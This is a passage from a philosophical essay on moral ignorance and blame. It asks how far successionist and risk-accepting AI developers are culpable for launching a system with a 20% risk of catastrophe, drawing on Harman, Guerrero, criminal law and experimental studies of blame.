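A developer in these surroundings may, like JoJo, win approval for caring about the wrong things and hear few objections at work. But *Excuses, excuses* also reports that developers think they are responsible for more than their assigned role, which gives them a reason to question what they are asked to build. And people who use "doomer" as an insult have at least heard that some people fear an AI catastrophe.

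Developers also enter this world as adults, usually after an ordinary education, and they can leave it. Arpaly is more suspicious of people who adopt a belief as teenagers or adults amid fierce disagreement, because they may have wanted it to be true. AI developers meet plenty of disagreement, such as the protests against data centres and the booing at college graduations that Sun mentions.

On Wolf's account, these surroundings would do little to reduce blame, since both developers can still learn what is wrong with their views. Mason would also have little reason to be lenient, because working among ambitious people doesn't damage someone as JoJo's childhood damaged him. But on Faraci and Shoemaker's suggestion, the surroundings would reduce blame somewhat if they made the truth harder to see. They would then reduce it more for a 22-year-old who has spent their whole adult life in these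 circles than for a founder who helped to make "doomer" an insult.

It may still seem unfair that two similar graduates can end up with different moral views because one joined an AI company and the other a hospital. Harman replies that bad luck can make people blameworthy. She argues that someone who drives after one glass of wine too many and kills a child is more to blame than someone who drives after drinking the same amount and meets no child. But both drivers were already at fault for driving, whereas the graduate who joined the AI company may have done nothing wrong until they acted on the views they picked up there.

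### When the moral question is hard

Some moral questions are hard even for people with good upbringings and critical colleagues. People have condemned killing for thousands of years, but until recently few had reason to ask whether it would be wrong for machines to replace humanity. Philosophers who have studied the question disagree, and someone who thinks carefully could easily get it wrong.

This helps the successionist less than it seems to. The deaths alone are reason enough to stop, even for a developer who wrongly decides that the human future doesn't matter. The successionist in the table goes ahead only because they also give the deaths no weight, which is a mistake about the wrongness of killing.

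Difficulty is a stronger excuse for the caring successionist, whose mistake concerns the long-disputed question of whether benefits to some can compensate for killing others. The risk-accepter also faces a fairly hard question about how to weigh a chance of much longer lives against a chance of death for everyone. But this question is less new, because societies have long had to decide which risks people may impose on one another.

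Harman doesn't think the difficulty of a moral question excuses people who get it wrong. She considers the moderate view that a false moral belief excuses people only if they investigated the question properly and had enough evidence to justify the belief. She notes that this is stricter than the usual standard for factual mistakes, since an honest slip in reasoning can excuse someone even if it leaves them with an unjustified belief. She also argues that if false moral beliefs can be justified, the gangster's could be, by what others told him or by a clever argument, and he would still be to blame for the murder.

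A defender of the moderate position could answer that the wrongness of murder is an easy question, so nobody can be justified in getting it wrong. Harman replies that no moral question is easy or hard in itself. Some questions that look easy to us looked hard to our ancestors, and our descendants will probably find some of our hard questions easy. If difficulty instead depends on the person, we can imagine a gangster who would find it very hard to see that he must not kill the shopkeeper, even though he knows that he is killing an innocent man.

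This is a good argument against treating difficulty as a full excuse, but it doesn't rule out a partial one. Suppose one gangster could see his mistake after a minute's thought, while another would have to give up nearly everything his family taught him. Both are to blame for murder, but the first seems worse. Harman could say that the first cares even less about his victim, but we would think so only because the truth was so easy for him to see.

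A developer can claim difficulty as an excuse only if they have made a serious attempt at the question. Someone who picked up successionism at a party and never thought about it again can't blame their mistake on how hard the question is.

### What others would have done

Arpaly thinks even honest moral ignorance is no excuse, but she wants to explain why we are lenient towards people who do what everyone around them does. Her example is Vera, who thinks everyone should be vegan. Vera believes that most of her friends know they shouldn't eat meat and just don't want to give up their favourite foods. She likes them anyway and isn't angry with them. Since she doesn't think they are ignorant, ignorance can't be the reason for her leniency.

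One explanation, suggested by Arpaly, is that we often judge people by their "value over replacement moral agent". The idea comes from baseball, where statisticians compare a player with a "replacement" whom the team could easily hire for minimal pay. We tend to excuse someone who commits a crime under threat of death, for example, because few people would do better. In the Harry Potter books, the heroes expect one another to die rather than do something terrible, so they have no sympathy for a traitor who makes this excuse.

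Arpaly points out that the result depends on whom we choose as the replacement. A father who does more housework and childcare than most fathers, but much less than his wife, compares well with other fathers but badly with other parents.

Colleagues are a poor standard for judging a developer, because people who object to the risk may leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. Each such departure makes the remaining staff less cautious on average, so everyone who stays would look better by comparison without having changed. Sun told Qureshi that successionist views are not common in the labs, so the successionist would do badly even by this standard. The risk-accepter looks more typical, since many researchers admit that the technology is dangerous and keep building it.

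Both developers do very badly compared with engineers who design aircraft or bridges, who would never accept a 20% chance of disaster. Members of the public might also refuse the risk, but they don't face a developer's temptations. An ordinary person with the same salary, friends and hope of curing diseases might well launch too. Arpaly mentions experiments in which people ignored smoke from another room because everyone around them ignored it. If most people would give in to the same pressures, the risk-accepter could be considerably less blameworthy. This would excuse the successionist less, because that view is unusual even among people who face those pressures.

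Aircraft engineers seem the fairest comparison. They have salaries and ambitions too, and we still expect them to refuse to approve an unsafe plane, because other people's lives depend on them. A developer whose system could kill everyone has at least as much responsibility, so neither developer should get less blame for being typical of the AI industry.

Arpaly also suggests that common wrongs may be just as blameworthy as rare ones but harder to be angry about. Anger, like other kinds of displeasure, depends on what we are used to. A guest used to luxury may find a hotel bed uncomfortable, while one who normally sleeps on a bed that is too small enjoys it. Vera fully expects her friends to eat meat, so she would struggle to stay angry with them even if she tried. We can easily mistake this lack of anger for a judgement that someone is not to blame. Researchers who discuss the odds of extinction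 over lunch may likewise feel no anger at a colleague who accepts a 20% risk, because they are used to hearing such views.

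## Developers who are unsure whether their moral view is right

The successionist and the risk-accepter in our table have no doubts about their moral views, but many people would be less sure. Suppose a developer has a credence (degree of confidence) of 0.7 that AI succession is fine and 0.3 that it is gravely wrong, and builds the system anyway.

An unsure developer has a weaker excuse than one with no doubts, even if the parity thesis is true. Anne believed the powder was sugar, whereas Alice knew it might be cyanide. The unsure developer is like Alice, except that the developer's doubt is about morality. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, considers a wrongdoer who pleads ignorance but admits having had a 30% credence that the act was wrong. She thinks this is a poor defence if the person knew that another option was permissible.

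Rosen says in a footnote that people who act from blameless ignorance are blameless if the act would have been blameless had things been as they took them to be. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, points out that it is unclear how someone who is truly uncertain "takes things to be". This problem applies to our developer, who believes only that succession is probably fine.

An unsure developer might still have a settled belief about what to do when unsure, for example that people may always act on the moral view they find most likely. If that belief is false but the developer is not to blame for holding it, the developer could still be excused under the parity thesis. A developer who stopped thinking about the doubt has no such belief to appeal to.

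### Douglas and the pig

Guerrero's main example is Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner but wonders whether pigs matter enough morally to make this wrong. He makes a reasonable effort to find out but can't decide. He has other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible, but he likes the taste of pork, so he kills the pig. Guerrero supposes that the pig did matter enough, and that Douglas would have spared it if he had known.

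Douglas acts from moral ignorance, and he isn't to blame for the ignorance, because the question is hard and he took it seriously. Guerrero thinks he is still to blame for killing the pig, because he knew that he didn't know whether it was wrong. If so, Rosen is wrong that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.

Guerrero proposes a general principle called "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If you know that you don't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, you are to blame for killing it unless you believe that something of substantial moral significance compels you to. This holds even if the organism turns out not to matter, just as a driver who speeds through a stop sign is reckless even if the road is empty. Guerrero also asks us to imagine rational visitors from space who can't tell whether humans matter. We would want them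 to follow the principle and would think they ought to.

One objection is that almost nothing is certain, so under this principle even someone who is 95% sure that trees don't matter would be to blame for using paper. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people who are less than about 80% confident, which would still cover our developer. But he thinks that even someone with strange doubts about trees does something blameworthy if they ignore those doubts for no good reason.

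Rosen could make the narrower claim that blameless ignorance excuses people who don't realise they are ignorant. Guerrero grants that this may be true. But it seems to reward dogmatism, since a successionist who listens to critics and becomes less confident loses an excuse that a more stubborn colleague keeps. Guerrero, who like Rosen thinks higher stakes call for more care, answers that the stubborn colleague probably never had the excuse. Few people who investigated succession as carefully as the stakes require would end up with no doubts.

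### Caution about people and about machines

The principle doesn't strictly apply to a developer who knows that humans matter but is unsure whether it is permissible to replace them. But it would be odd to require more caution with a pig that might matter than with people who certainly do. Guerrero thinks similar principles hold for other moral risks. He says that if you knew driving might be catastrophic for future people, you could hardly justify it to them by explaining that you "really hate the bus".

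A developer could appeal to the exception and say that they had to build for the sake of future machines' happiness or the people now dying of disease. Guerrero would accept even a mistaken belief of this kind if the developer had thought about it carefully enough. But the developer must believe that they have a decisive moral reason to build now. The risk-accepter who wants to save dying patients might believe this. Someone who thinks that succession would be fine but that a delay would do little harm would find it harder to believe.

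Guerrero's principle about killing covers only living organisms, but two related principles could apply to AI systems. "Don't Know, Don't Destroy" applies to any entity that might have moral value, and "Don't Know, Don't Injure" applies to any entity that might feel pain. A developer who suspects that a system can suffer would therefore need a moral reason to train it in ways that might hurt it. Successionists who expect machines to matter morally one day should be especially careful with existing systems.

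None of this is a reason to build successors, because nobody can hurt or destroy a machine that doesn't exist. None of this forbids shutting down a dangerous system to save people, either. Guerrero thinks that someone forced to kill either an organism that might matter or a human infant should kill the organism.

Whether a machine can feel pain is also a factual question. People who think that only factual doubts require caution can therefore agree that we should be careful with AI systems. They would disagree with Guerrero only about moral doubts, such as whether a machine's pain matters as much as a person's.

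### What a 30% doubt should do

Suppose that the system would certainly replace humanity, so that only the moral question is open. If succession is gravely wrong, building the system is wrong by 1000 units. If succession is good, waiting is wrong by 10 units, because it delays something good. With credences of 0.3 and 0.7, the expected wrong is

Building: 0.3 × 1000 = 300

Waiting: 0.7 × 10 = 7

The developer should wait, even though they think succession is probably fine. Building would have the lower expected wrong only if their credence that succession is gravely wrong were below 10/1010, or about 1%.

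Guerrero mentions a calculation like this for Douglas. If there is an even chance that killing the pig is wrong by 100 points, killing it would have to do more than 50 points of good to be justified. He doesn't rely on such calculations, because people rarely have such precise probabilities and values. Our developer doesn't need much precision, since any one of the two probabilities and two values could be off by a factor of two without changing the answer.

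### Comparing wrongs across moral theories

The sum requires measuring both wrongs in the same units, which many philosophers doubt we can do. Harman gives the example of someone who could push one person in front of a train to save five. A utilitarian thinks it is wrong not to push, and a follower of Kant thinks it is wrong to push. It is very hard to say whether letting the five die is as bad for the utilitarian as killing the one is for the follower of Kant. Sepielli (2018), who thinks that people should take moral uncertainty into account, calls this one of the most serious worries about doing so.

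If the 1000 and the 10 come from different theories, there is no obvious way to set the ratio between them. We could give both theories equal weight by counting the worst choice on each as one unit of wrong. The expected wrong is then 0.3 for building and 0.7 for waiting, so the developer should build. We could also avoid comparing amounts of wrong across theories. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), based on a paper by William MacAskill, treats the question as a voting problem. In a simple vote weighted by credence, building would win by 0.7 to 0.3.

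| Rule for the unsure developer | Building | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected wrong, using 1000 and 10 | 300 | 7 | Wait |
| Minimise expected wrong, with equal stakes | 0.3 | 0.7 | Build |
| Act on the most likely moral view | 0.7 in favour | 0.3 in favour | Build |
| Choose the act most likely to be permissible, if a delay would be slightly wrong | 0.7 | 0.3 | Build |
| The same, if a delay would be permissible but less good | 0.7 | 1 | Wait |

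Giving the theories equal weight ignores the developer's belief that a delay would matter little and a wrongful replacement would matter enormously. Some moral views also share a unit for comparing what is at stake. The caring successionist from earlier agrees with the critics about how bad the deaths would be, and disputes only whether happy machines could make up for them. Someone who can't decide between those two positions can use the badness of the deaths to compare them. That unit isn't available to a person who is unsure whether the deaths matter at all.

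Even if the theories are comparable, a theory that promises vast value could reverse the result. The developer should build if waiting would lose more than about 429 units when succession is good. We saw that waiting 50 years might lose one part in 20 million of a civilisation that lasts a billion years. That loss would exceed 429 units if the whole civilisation were worth more than about 8.6 billion units, which is plausible on a theory that counts 10^58 digital people. Even a theory the developer finds very unlikely could have this effect. If it put the wrong of waiting at a trillion units, a credence of one in a billion would bring the expected wrong to 1,000 units.

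On other theories, the loss of humanity could be just as enormous, because humans might fill the universe with happy people if they survive. The decision would then depend on tiny credences in extreme theories, and the developer's main view, that succession is probably fine and can wait, would hardly matter.

### Harman and Weatherson against hedging

Harman thinks we don't need to solve these problems, because a person's moral doubts usually make no difference to what they should do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

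1. If what people should do depends on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what it requires.
2. People are to blame only for doing what they should not have done, given their whole state of mind.
3. So if it does depend on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral view is not to blame for acting on it.
4. But some such people, like the gangster, are to blame.
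5. So what people should do does not depend on their moral credences.

Harman accepts that factual doubts matter. In her example, a police officer named Barbara has promised to practise shooting but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Bernard, a slaveholder, is 90% sure that he ought to beat his slaves but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is gravely wrong. He should not beat them either, but Harman thinks this is because he knows he would be beating captive people, not because of his moral doubt.

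Harman gives the case of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught his son. He is 90% sure that he should, but a speaker has left him 10% convinced that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong. If the speaker makes the wrong sound grave enough, hedging requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks that Bob should teach his daughter, and that she would be right to resent him if he refused.

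The vast-value problem produces a much worse case. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that killing everyone to make room for machines would be monstrous, but has a 1% credence in a theory on which it would be wonderful. If the theory assigns enough value to that outcome, hedging requires the developer to kill everyone. Harman can simply say that the developer should not kill everyone.

Harman thinks our original developer is to blame because they know what they would be doing to people, and that they would be to blame even if they had no doubts about their moral view. She might think the doubt counts slightly in their favour, since she treats moral belief as a form of caring, and half-believing that the act is wrong could be a way of partly caring. Guerrero, by contrast, thinks the doubt removes the excuse.

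Weatherson also denies that taking a moral risk is wrong in itself. A cook shouldn't use a bottle that might contain arsenic. But Martha has studied the ethics of eating meat and is almost sure, correctly, that it is permissible, and Weatherson holds that she may eat her steak. He thinks she is more like Bruce, who plays video games with his friends instead of visiting an art gallery. Bruce believes, correctly, that art wouldn't do more for his welfare, though he slightly suspects that it would. If he went to the gallery because of this suspicion, he would be pursuing his welfare "whatever that may be" rather than the things that make his life good.

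Weatherson adds that the simplest principle of moral caution undermines itself. Suppose it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe option is available. A developer who knew this and had any doubt about whether building was wrong could deduce that it was, and would no longer be in doubt. Guerrero's principle avoids this problem because it makes taking the risk blameworthy without implying that the act is wrong.

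Martha is right about meat, though, whereas we have assumed that our developer is wrong about succession, so Weatherson's argument doesn't help the developer. The developer has done something wrong whether or not they were also reckless. Weatherson also concedes that someone with a factual doubt, who thinks that animals might have souls and that killing them is wrong if they do, should not eat them. He even says that Guerrero's arguments might succeed if they are about the risk of showing a particular vice, such as cowardice.

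Weatherson's objection about motives is also open to question. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies that hedging requires a concern for rightness as such, and adds that a bad motive for following a norm wouldn't show the norm to be false. A developer might wait out of concern for the people who would die, rather than concern for rightness as such.

### Irrational or immoral?

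Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* (*Utilitas*), replies that Harman's argument works only against theories that base what people *morally* ought to do on whatever they happen to believe, however poor their reasons. According to Geyer, nobody defends the few theories that fit this description.

One solution is to consider only credences that the evidence supports. Geyer suspects that we blame Harman's gangster because we assume his beliefs are unjustified. The more Geyer imagines a family and culture in which every trusted authority approved of such killings, the weaker the urge to blame him becomes. Geyer also describes Glinda, who has a justified view about abortion, and thinks we would not blame her for acting on it even if it were false. Harman would blame the gangster even if his belief were justified.

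Geyer's preferred answer is that theories of moral uncertainty are about what it is rational to do, not what is moral. The gangster may be acting rationally, given his beliefs, and still be to blame for murder. On this view, the second step of Harman's argument does not apply to the theories she is attacking.

Harman anticipated a similar move and thought it would make the theories uninteresting. We could likewise ask what someone should believe about the age of the Earth if she ignored the scientists and considered only the word of a friend who says 6,000 years, but nobody needs the answer. Sepielli (2017) replies in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* that a theory of moral uncertainty describes a person's best attempt at doing what they really have reason to do. That seems worth knowing for a developer who has to decide before philosophers agree.

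Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, is less sympathetic. Some facts are impossible to discover, but Hedden thinks moral truths are accessible in principle, so we have less need of a theory for people who don't know them. This is little help to a developer who has thought hard and is still unsure, though one who can postpone the launch can also keep thinking.

If Geyer is right, the comparison of 300 with 7 shows that our developer was irrational to build the system, but whether they were to blame depends partly on why they ignored their doubt. They might have misjudged how much would be lost by waiting, or read a philosopher who convinced them to act on the most likely view. Or they might have seen that almost nothing would be lost by waiting, and built the system anyway because they were impatient to see it work. In that last case, their excuse is much like that of Douglas, who killed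 the pig because he liked the taste.

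## How criminal law and ordinary people judge the two kinds of mistake

Criminal courts often acquit people who were mistaken about the facts, but they usually don't excuse ignorance of the law. This matches the asymmetry thesis only superficially, because people can be ignorant of the law without being ignorant of morality, and some of the main reasons for the rule about ignorance of the law have nothing to do with what anyone deserves.

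### Mistakes about the facts

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. *The Mistaken Law of Mistakes of Law* (England, 2024) examines how this principle conflicts with the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962, and many US states have drawn on it.

Under the Code, a mistake is a defence if it means the defendant lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is her own, hasn't committed theft, because she didn't mean to take another person's property. Even an unreasonable mistake can rule out the required state of mind, according to *Ignorance or Mistake*, the New Jersey courts' model jury instructions.

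The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and negligence as failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Negligence is not enough for a conviction unless a statute specifies otherwise.

Suppose a launch killed many people but courts still existed to try the developers. The doubter, who put the risk at one in ten thousand, would have been negligent at most. The successionist and the risk-accepter knew that the risk was 20%. Both would argue that it was justifiable, but the Code compares their conduct with that of a "law-abiding person", so a jury would decide whether it was. A developer could therefore escape a charge of recklessness by being wrong about the size of the risk, but not by being wrong about how much risk is acceptable.

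The Code also covers people who would have been guilty of an offence even if their mistaken belief had been true. A burglar who breaks into a house he thinks is a shop is still guilty, but only of the lesser offence he thought he was committing. Harman's test likewise denies a full excuse to someone whose act would have been wrong even if their belief were true. The Code adds a partial excuse, which would suit the developer who mistakes a 20% risk for a 2% one, and who might deserve only as much blame as someone who knowingly imposed a 2% risk.

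Ignorance is less of an excuse for people who suspect the truth. Under the Code, when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, a person who is aware that the fact is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. Peels similarly distinguishes disbelieving something from suspending judgement about it.

### Lambert, Cheek and ignorance of the law

Prosecutors don't normally have to prove that defendants knew they were committing a crime. The Model Penal Code makes narrow exceptions for defendants who didn't know about a law that hadn't been published or made reasonably available, and for those who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong.

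An honest misreading of the law is not enough to excuse a defendant. The casebook chapter *Mens Rea Part 2* includes the case of Marrero, a federal corrections officer whom police arrested in 1977 for carrying a gun. He thought the law allowed it, and said he had relied on the statute and on what fellow officers and teachers had told him. New York's highest court upheld his conviction.

The US Supreme Court was more lenient in Lambert v. California (1957). A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert had lived there for years without registering and said she had never heard of the ordinance. The Court overturned her conviction because nobody had shown that she knew, or probably knew, about the duty. Living in a city wouldn't prompt a person to ask whether they had to register.

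Cheek v. United States (1991) concerned an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns and claimed to believe that wages were not income. He could be guilty only if he knew about the tax law he broke, so the Court held that the jury should have considered his belief, even if it was unreasonable. Alter, Kernochan and Darley (2007), in *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense*, regard this as a step beyond earlier cases, in which the Court had protected people whose conduct looked innocent. Cheek also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional. The Court rejected this as a defence because it showed he knew what the laws required and had decided they were invalid. A second jury convicted him.

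### Why ignorance of the law is not moral ignorance

Whether a city has passed an ordinance is a matter of fact, so Lambert's ignorance was factual by our definitions, and she was more like Anne than like Harman's gangster. Lawyers distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong mainly because lawmakers have banned them. California, for example, can prosecute landowners who let water from artesian wells go to waste. A landowner who has never heard of this law may have no false moral beliefs.

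The gangster, by contrast, presumably knows that murder is illegal but thinks it is morally permissible. His moral belief is no defence. A successionist who knew that a launch was illegal but considered the law a prejudice in favour of humans would have no defence either.

The maxim about ignorance of the law is poor evidence for the asymmetry thesis, since it denies an excuse to people whose ignorance is factual. The law's treatment of the gangster fits the thesis better. But courts would have good reasons to convict him even if he didn't deserve blame, because he might kill again and because acquitting him would encourage others to claim similar beliefs.

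### What the insanity defence excuses

The insanity defence takes account of moral ignorance. Under the English M'Naghten rules of 1843, defendants have a defence if a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing, or from knowing that it was wrong. A man who strangles his wife under the delusion that he is squeezing lemons doesn't know what he is doing. A man who kills her knowingly, but under the delusion that God has commanded it, may not know that it is wrong.

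Many jurisdictions now ask whether a mental disorder left the defendant unable to appreciate that the act was wrong. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* points out that appreciating this takes more than knowing it. A person may know that an act is forbidden without grasping why it matters.

The insanity defence depends on an incapacity, so it supports Wolf more than Rosen. Wolf thought JoJo's upbringing had left him unable to tell right from wrong. A successionist who can explain the objections to their view and reply to them has no obvious incapacity. Courts that take "wrong" to mean morally wrong also usually apply society's standards, so having a different moral standard would not help the successionist.

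Rosen could ask why a disorder should excuse someone when an innocently acquired philosophy doesn't, if neither is the person's fault. Part of the answer is practical, since doctors can examine a defendant for a disorder but nobody can test whether someone acquired a philosophy innocently.

### Husak's case for excusing more people

Douglas Husak, a philosopher of law, argues in *Ignorance of Law* (2016) that the law should excuse ignorant offenders far more often. He presumes that criminal law should follow morality, so that people who deserve less blame get less punishment. On his account, people are to blame when they respond badly to the moral reasons they believe they have. Someone who doesn't realise that an act is wrong hasn't done this. So if two people commit the same crime and only one knows that it is wrong, the other deserves less punishment, and often none.

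Husak thinks blame depends mainly on whether people knew they were acting wrongly, not on whether they knew about a particular statute. He would still blame someone who suspected that an act was wrong and did it anyway, though less than someone who was sure. The developer with a 30% credence that AI succession is gravely wrong would be in this position.

Husak's argument easily covers Lambert, but it also seems to cover the gangster. His account of blame is close to Rosen's, so anyone who rejects Rosen's verdict on sincere wrongdoers will probably reject Husak's too. One can accept his conclusion about obscure regulations without accepting this account, because people like Lambert show no lack of concern for anyone. *Ignorance as a Moral Excuse* notes that Americans are subject to thousands of criminal laws, and that refusing to excuse ignorance of them often seems "unduly harsh and even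 perverse".

The traditional defence of the maxim is practical. Alter and colleagues list three reasons: a claim of ignorance is hard to disprove, the rule encourages people to learn the law, and defendants shouldn't be able to replace the law with their own interpretation of it. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted in 1881 that the rule punishes people who could not have known they were breaking the law, but he thought that "justice to the individual is rightly outweighed by the larger interests" at stake. This argument defends punishing some people even though they don't deserve it.

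The practical reasons aren't decisive either. Defendants can also lie about mistakes of fact, and juries already have to decide whether to believe them. The law could make defendants prove their ignorance, as the Code does for people who relied on an official statement. The worry about incentives is more serious for companies, because an AI developer would have a reason not to hire lawyers if ignorance always excused. But the law could punish developers for failing to find out what it requires, without treating them as if they had known. That would still deter people from staying ignorant, though perhaps less than the present rule does.

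Another argument is based on desert. The legal scholar Henry Hart held that people who do something inherently wrong are culpable for not knowing society's moral consensus, so he thought the maxim should apply only to such acts. His argument supports convicting the gangster but not Lambert. Rosen would reply that a person can fail to know or accept the consensus without being at fault.

### How ordinary people treat ignorance of the law

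Alter and colleagues ran four studies to see whether ordinary people agree with the maxim. In the fourth, 172 Princeton University staff members each read about a defendant who had either taken too much cash out of the country or removed a corpse from a morgue. The researchers varied whether the defendant knew about the law and whether the motive was good or bad. For example, the cash was either for rescuing child prostitutes in Thailand or for a sex tour. The researchers excluded participants who misjudged the defendant's knowledge or motives, which left 137.

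On a scale from 0 (no sentence) to 7 (the maximum), the average sentence was 1.96 for defendants who didn't know the law and 3.25 for those who did. It was 1.51 for defendants with good motives and 3.39 for those with bad ones. Participants were more lenient than the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, at least for fairly obscure laws. But the study didn't test moral ignorance, because it didn't include a defendant who sincerely thought sex tours were fine.

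### Blame for sincere moral mistakes

*The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* (Theisen and Andow, 2026) reports the two newest experiments on moral ignorance, with 500 participants in total. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) includes an earlier version of the study, with a single experiment on 251 German speakers.

In that experiment, participants picked five everyday actions they considered wrong from a list of 39. They then rated how much blame a person deserved for one of those actions. For example, they might rate Nick, who often eats meat. After learning that Nick thought this was acceptable, they could change their rating. The researchers varied whether he had thought carefully about the question and whether the arguments and experiences available to him all favoured his view. In a control version, participants learned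 only that nobody knew what Nick thought.

On a 100-point scale, blame fell by less than a tenth of a point on average when participants learned of the false moral belief, and by about 1.5 points in the control version. Careful thought combined with one-sided evidence reduced blame the most, but not by significantly more than the control. That reduction was less than a quarter of what earlier researchers found when people learned that a wrongdoer had acted unintentionally.

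In the 2026 paper's two experiments, one-sided evidence reduced blame slightly, but careful thought had no consistent effect. This is some evidence that ordinary people don't share Rosen's view, though Rosen doesn't claim that they do. Participants also blamed people less for acts whose wrongness they found hard to judge, regardless of whether the person was morally ignorant.

Only a third of participants believed that a person described as careful and as having only one-sided evidence was really like that. In an exploratory analysis of those who did, moral ignorance reduced blame by a moderate to large amount. Theisen and Andow suggest that moral ignorance can excuse in principle, but many people won't believe a conscientious person could be unable to find the moral truth. If so, many participants may have rejected the description of Nick rather than the parity thesis.

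Theisen also reviews an experiment that bears on Harman's claim that a sincere opponent of same-sex marriage is worse than one who opposes it for money. Participants thought an act was more wrong when the person doing it knew it was wrong, but they thought better of that person's character than of someone's who didn't know. People may therefore disagree about Harman's example because some are judging the act and others the person.

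### Comparing moral and factual mistakes

In a 2016 study of ten societies, eight of them small-scale, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and his colleagues compared false moral beliefs with false factual ones in the same experiment, which Theisen and Andow didn't do. In the moral version, a man hits someone because he believes that striking a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy. On average, participants judged this more harshly than an ordinary intentional blow. A mistake of fact tended to soften their judgements, though the amount varied by society.

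The asymmetry thesis predicts this pattern, but the moral belief was particularly ugly. Participants might have been kinder to someone who had weighed two serious values wrongly, as the caring successionist does. Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that the influence of mental states on moral judgement depends on context as well as culture, so we shouldn't expect one experiment to reveal a universal rule.

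Other studies have looked only at factual ignorance. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi found in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* that people's blame depends on whether the wrongdoer knew the facts. Zultan, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2023) found that participants held people more responsible for harm if they had chosen to stay ignorant than if their ignorance was unintentional. Participants also inferred that those who chose ignorance were more likely to have suspected the harm. They would probably have little sympathy for a developer who doubted the risk of catastrophe and refused to commission a study of it.

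### JoJo, Tom and the effect of upbringing

Wolf expected people to agree that JoJo, the dictator's son, is not responsible for his cruelty. Faraci and Shoemaker tested this in 2010 by giving three versions of the story to groups of 30 students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. When the story left out his childhood, the average was 5.8. When he grew up copying his father in a country cut off from the world, the average was 4.77. In the last version, he had the same childhood but also spent a year abroad, where he saw leaders treat people with respect. The average was 4.93, not significantly different from 4.77.

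The year abroad did not remove most of the students' sympathy for JoJo. We might expect it to have done so if they had been excusing his ignorance, so the result suggests that they were responding to his upbringing. Faraci and Shoemaker still think ignorance could explain the result, because a year abroad may not be enough to overcome such a childhood. They also admit that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

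For *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014), they invented Tom, a racist who believes he has a moral duty to humiliate people who aren't white. Tom sees a black man fall in the street and either spits on him or, against his own moral beliefs, helps him up. Each of the four versions had between 83 and 85 participants, and the ratings again ran from 1 to 7:

| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
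|---|---|---|
| Taught to respect everyone, became a racist as an adult | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught racism on an isolated island | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Tom's racist upbringing reduced blame for his bad act and increased praise for his good one. This complicates the comparison with factual ignorance, which is supposed to reduce both. The increased praise fits Arpaly's view that Huckleberry Finn deserves credit for helping Jim. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that Tom's childhood made it harder for him to see what was right, so people forgive him more readily for failing and admire him more for succeeding.

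But Tom has the same false moral belief in every version. The experiment varies how he acquired it and never compares him with someone who spits while knowing it is wrong, so it shows that upbringing affects blame, not that moral ignorance does. Theisen adds that participants may have pitied Tom for his childhood. Tom's near-maximum score of 6.68 after a decent upbringing suggests that his sincere belief did little by itself to reduce blame.

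Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, repeated the experiment with 307 people recruited online and also asked whether Tom's act expressed who he was "deep down inside". Participants thought that spitting expressed this less if Tom had a racist upbringing, and these answers statistically accounted for part of the pattern in praise and blame. People may be lenient because the act seems less truly Tom's, not because he didn't know better. But the analysis can't prove which judgement caused the other, because participants might first decide how much to blame Tom and then describe his true self to match.

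These results matter most where a philosopher has appealed to what everyone supposedly thinks, as Wolf did about JoJo. They can't show who deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong about that, as majorities have been about slavery. The law can't show this either, because legal rules have to balance desert against proof and deterrence.

None of these experiments used AI developers. A useful experiment would describe the same launch by a doubter, a successionist and a developer who knew that launching was wrong, and would give the doubter and the successionist the same upbringing and equally careful habits of thought. It would also have to check whether participants believed the description, because Theisen and Andow's results suggest that many would not accept that the successionist had been careful.
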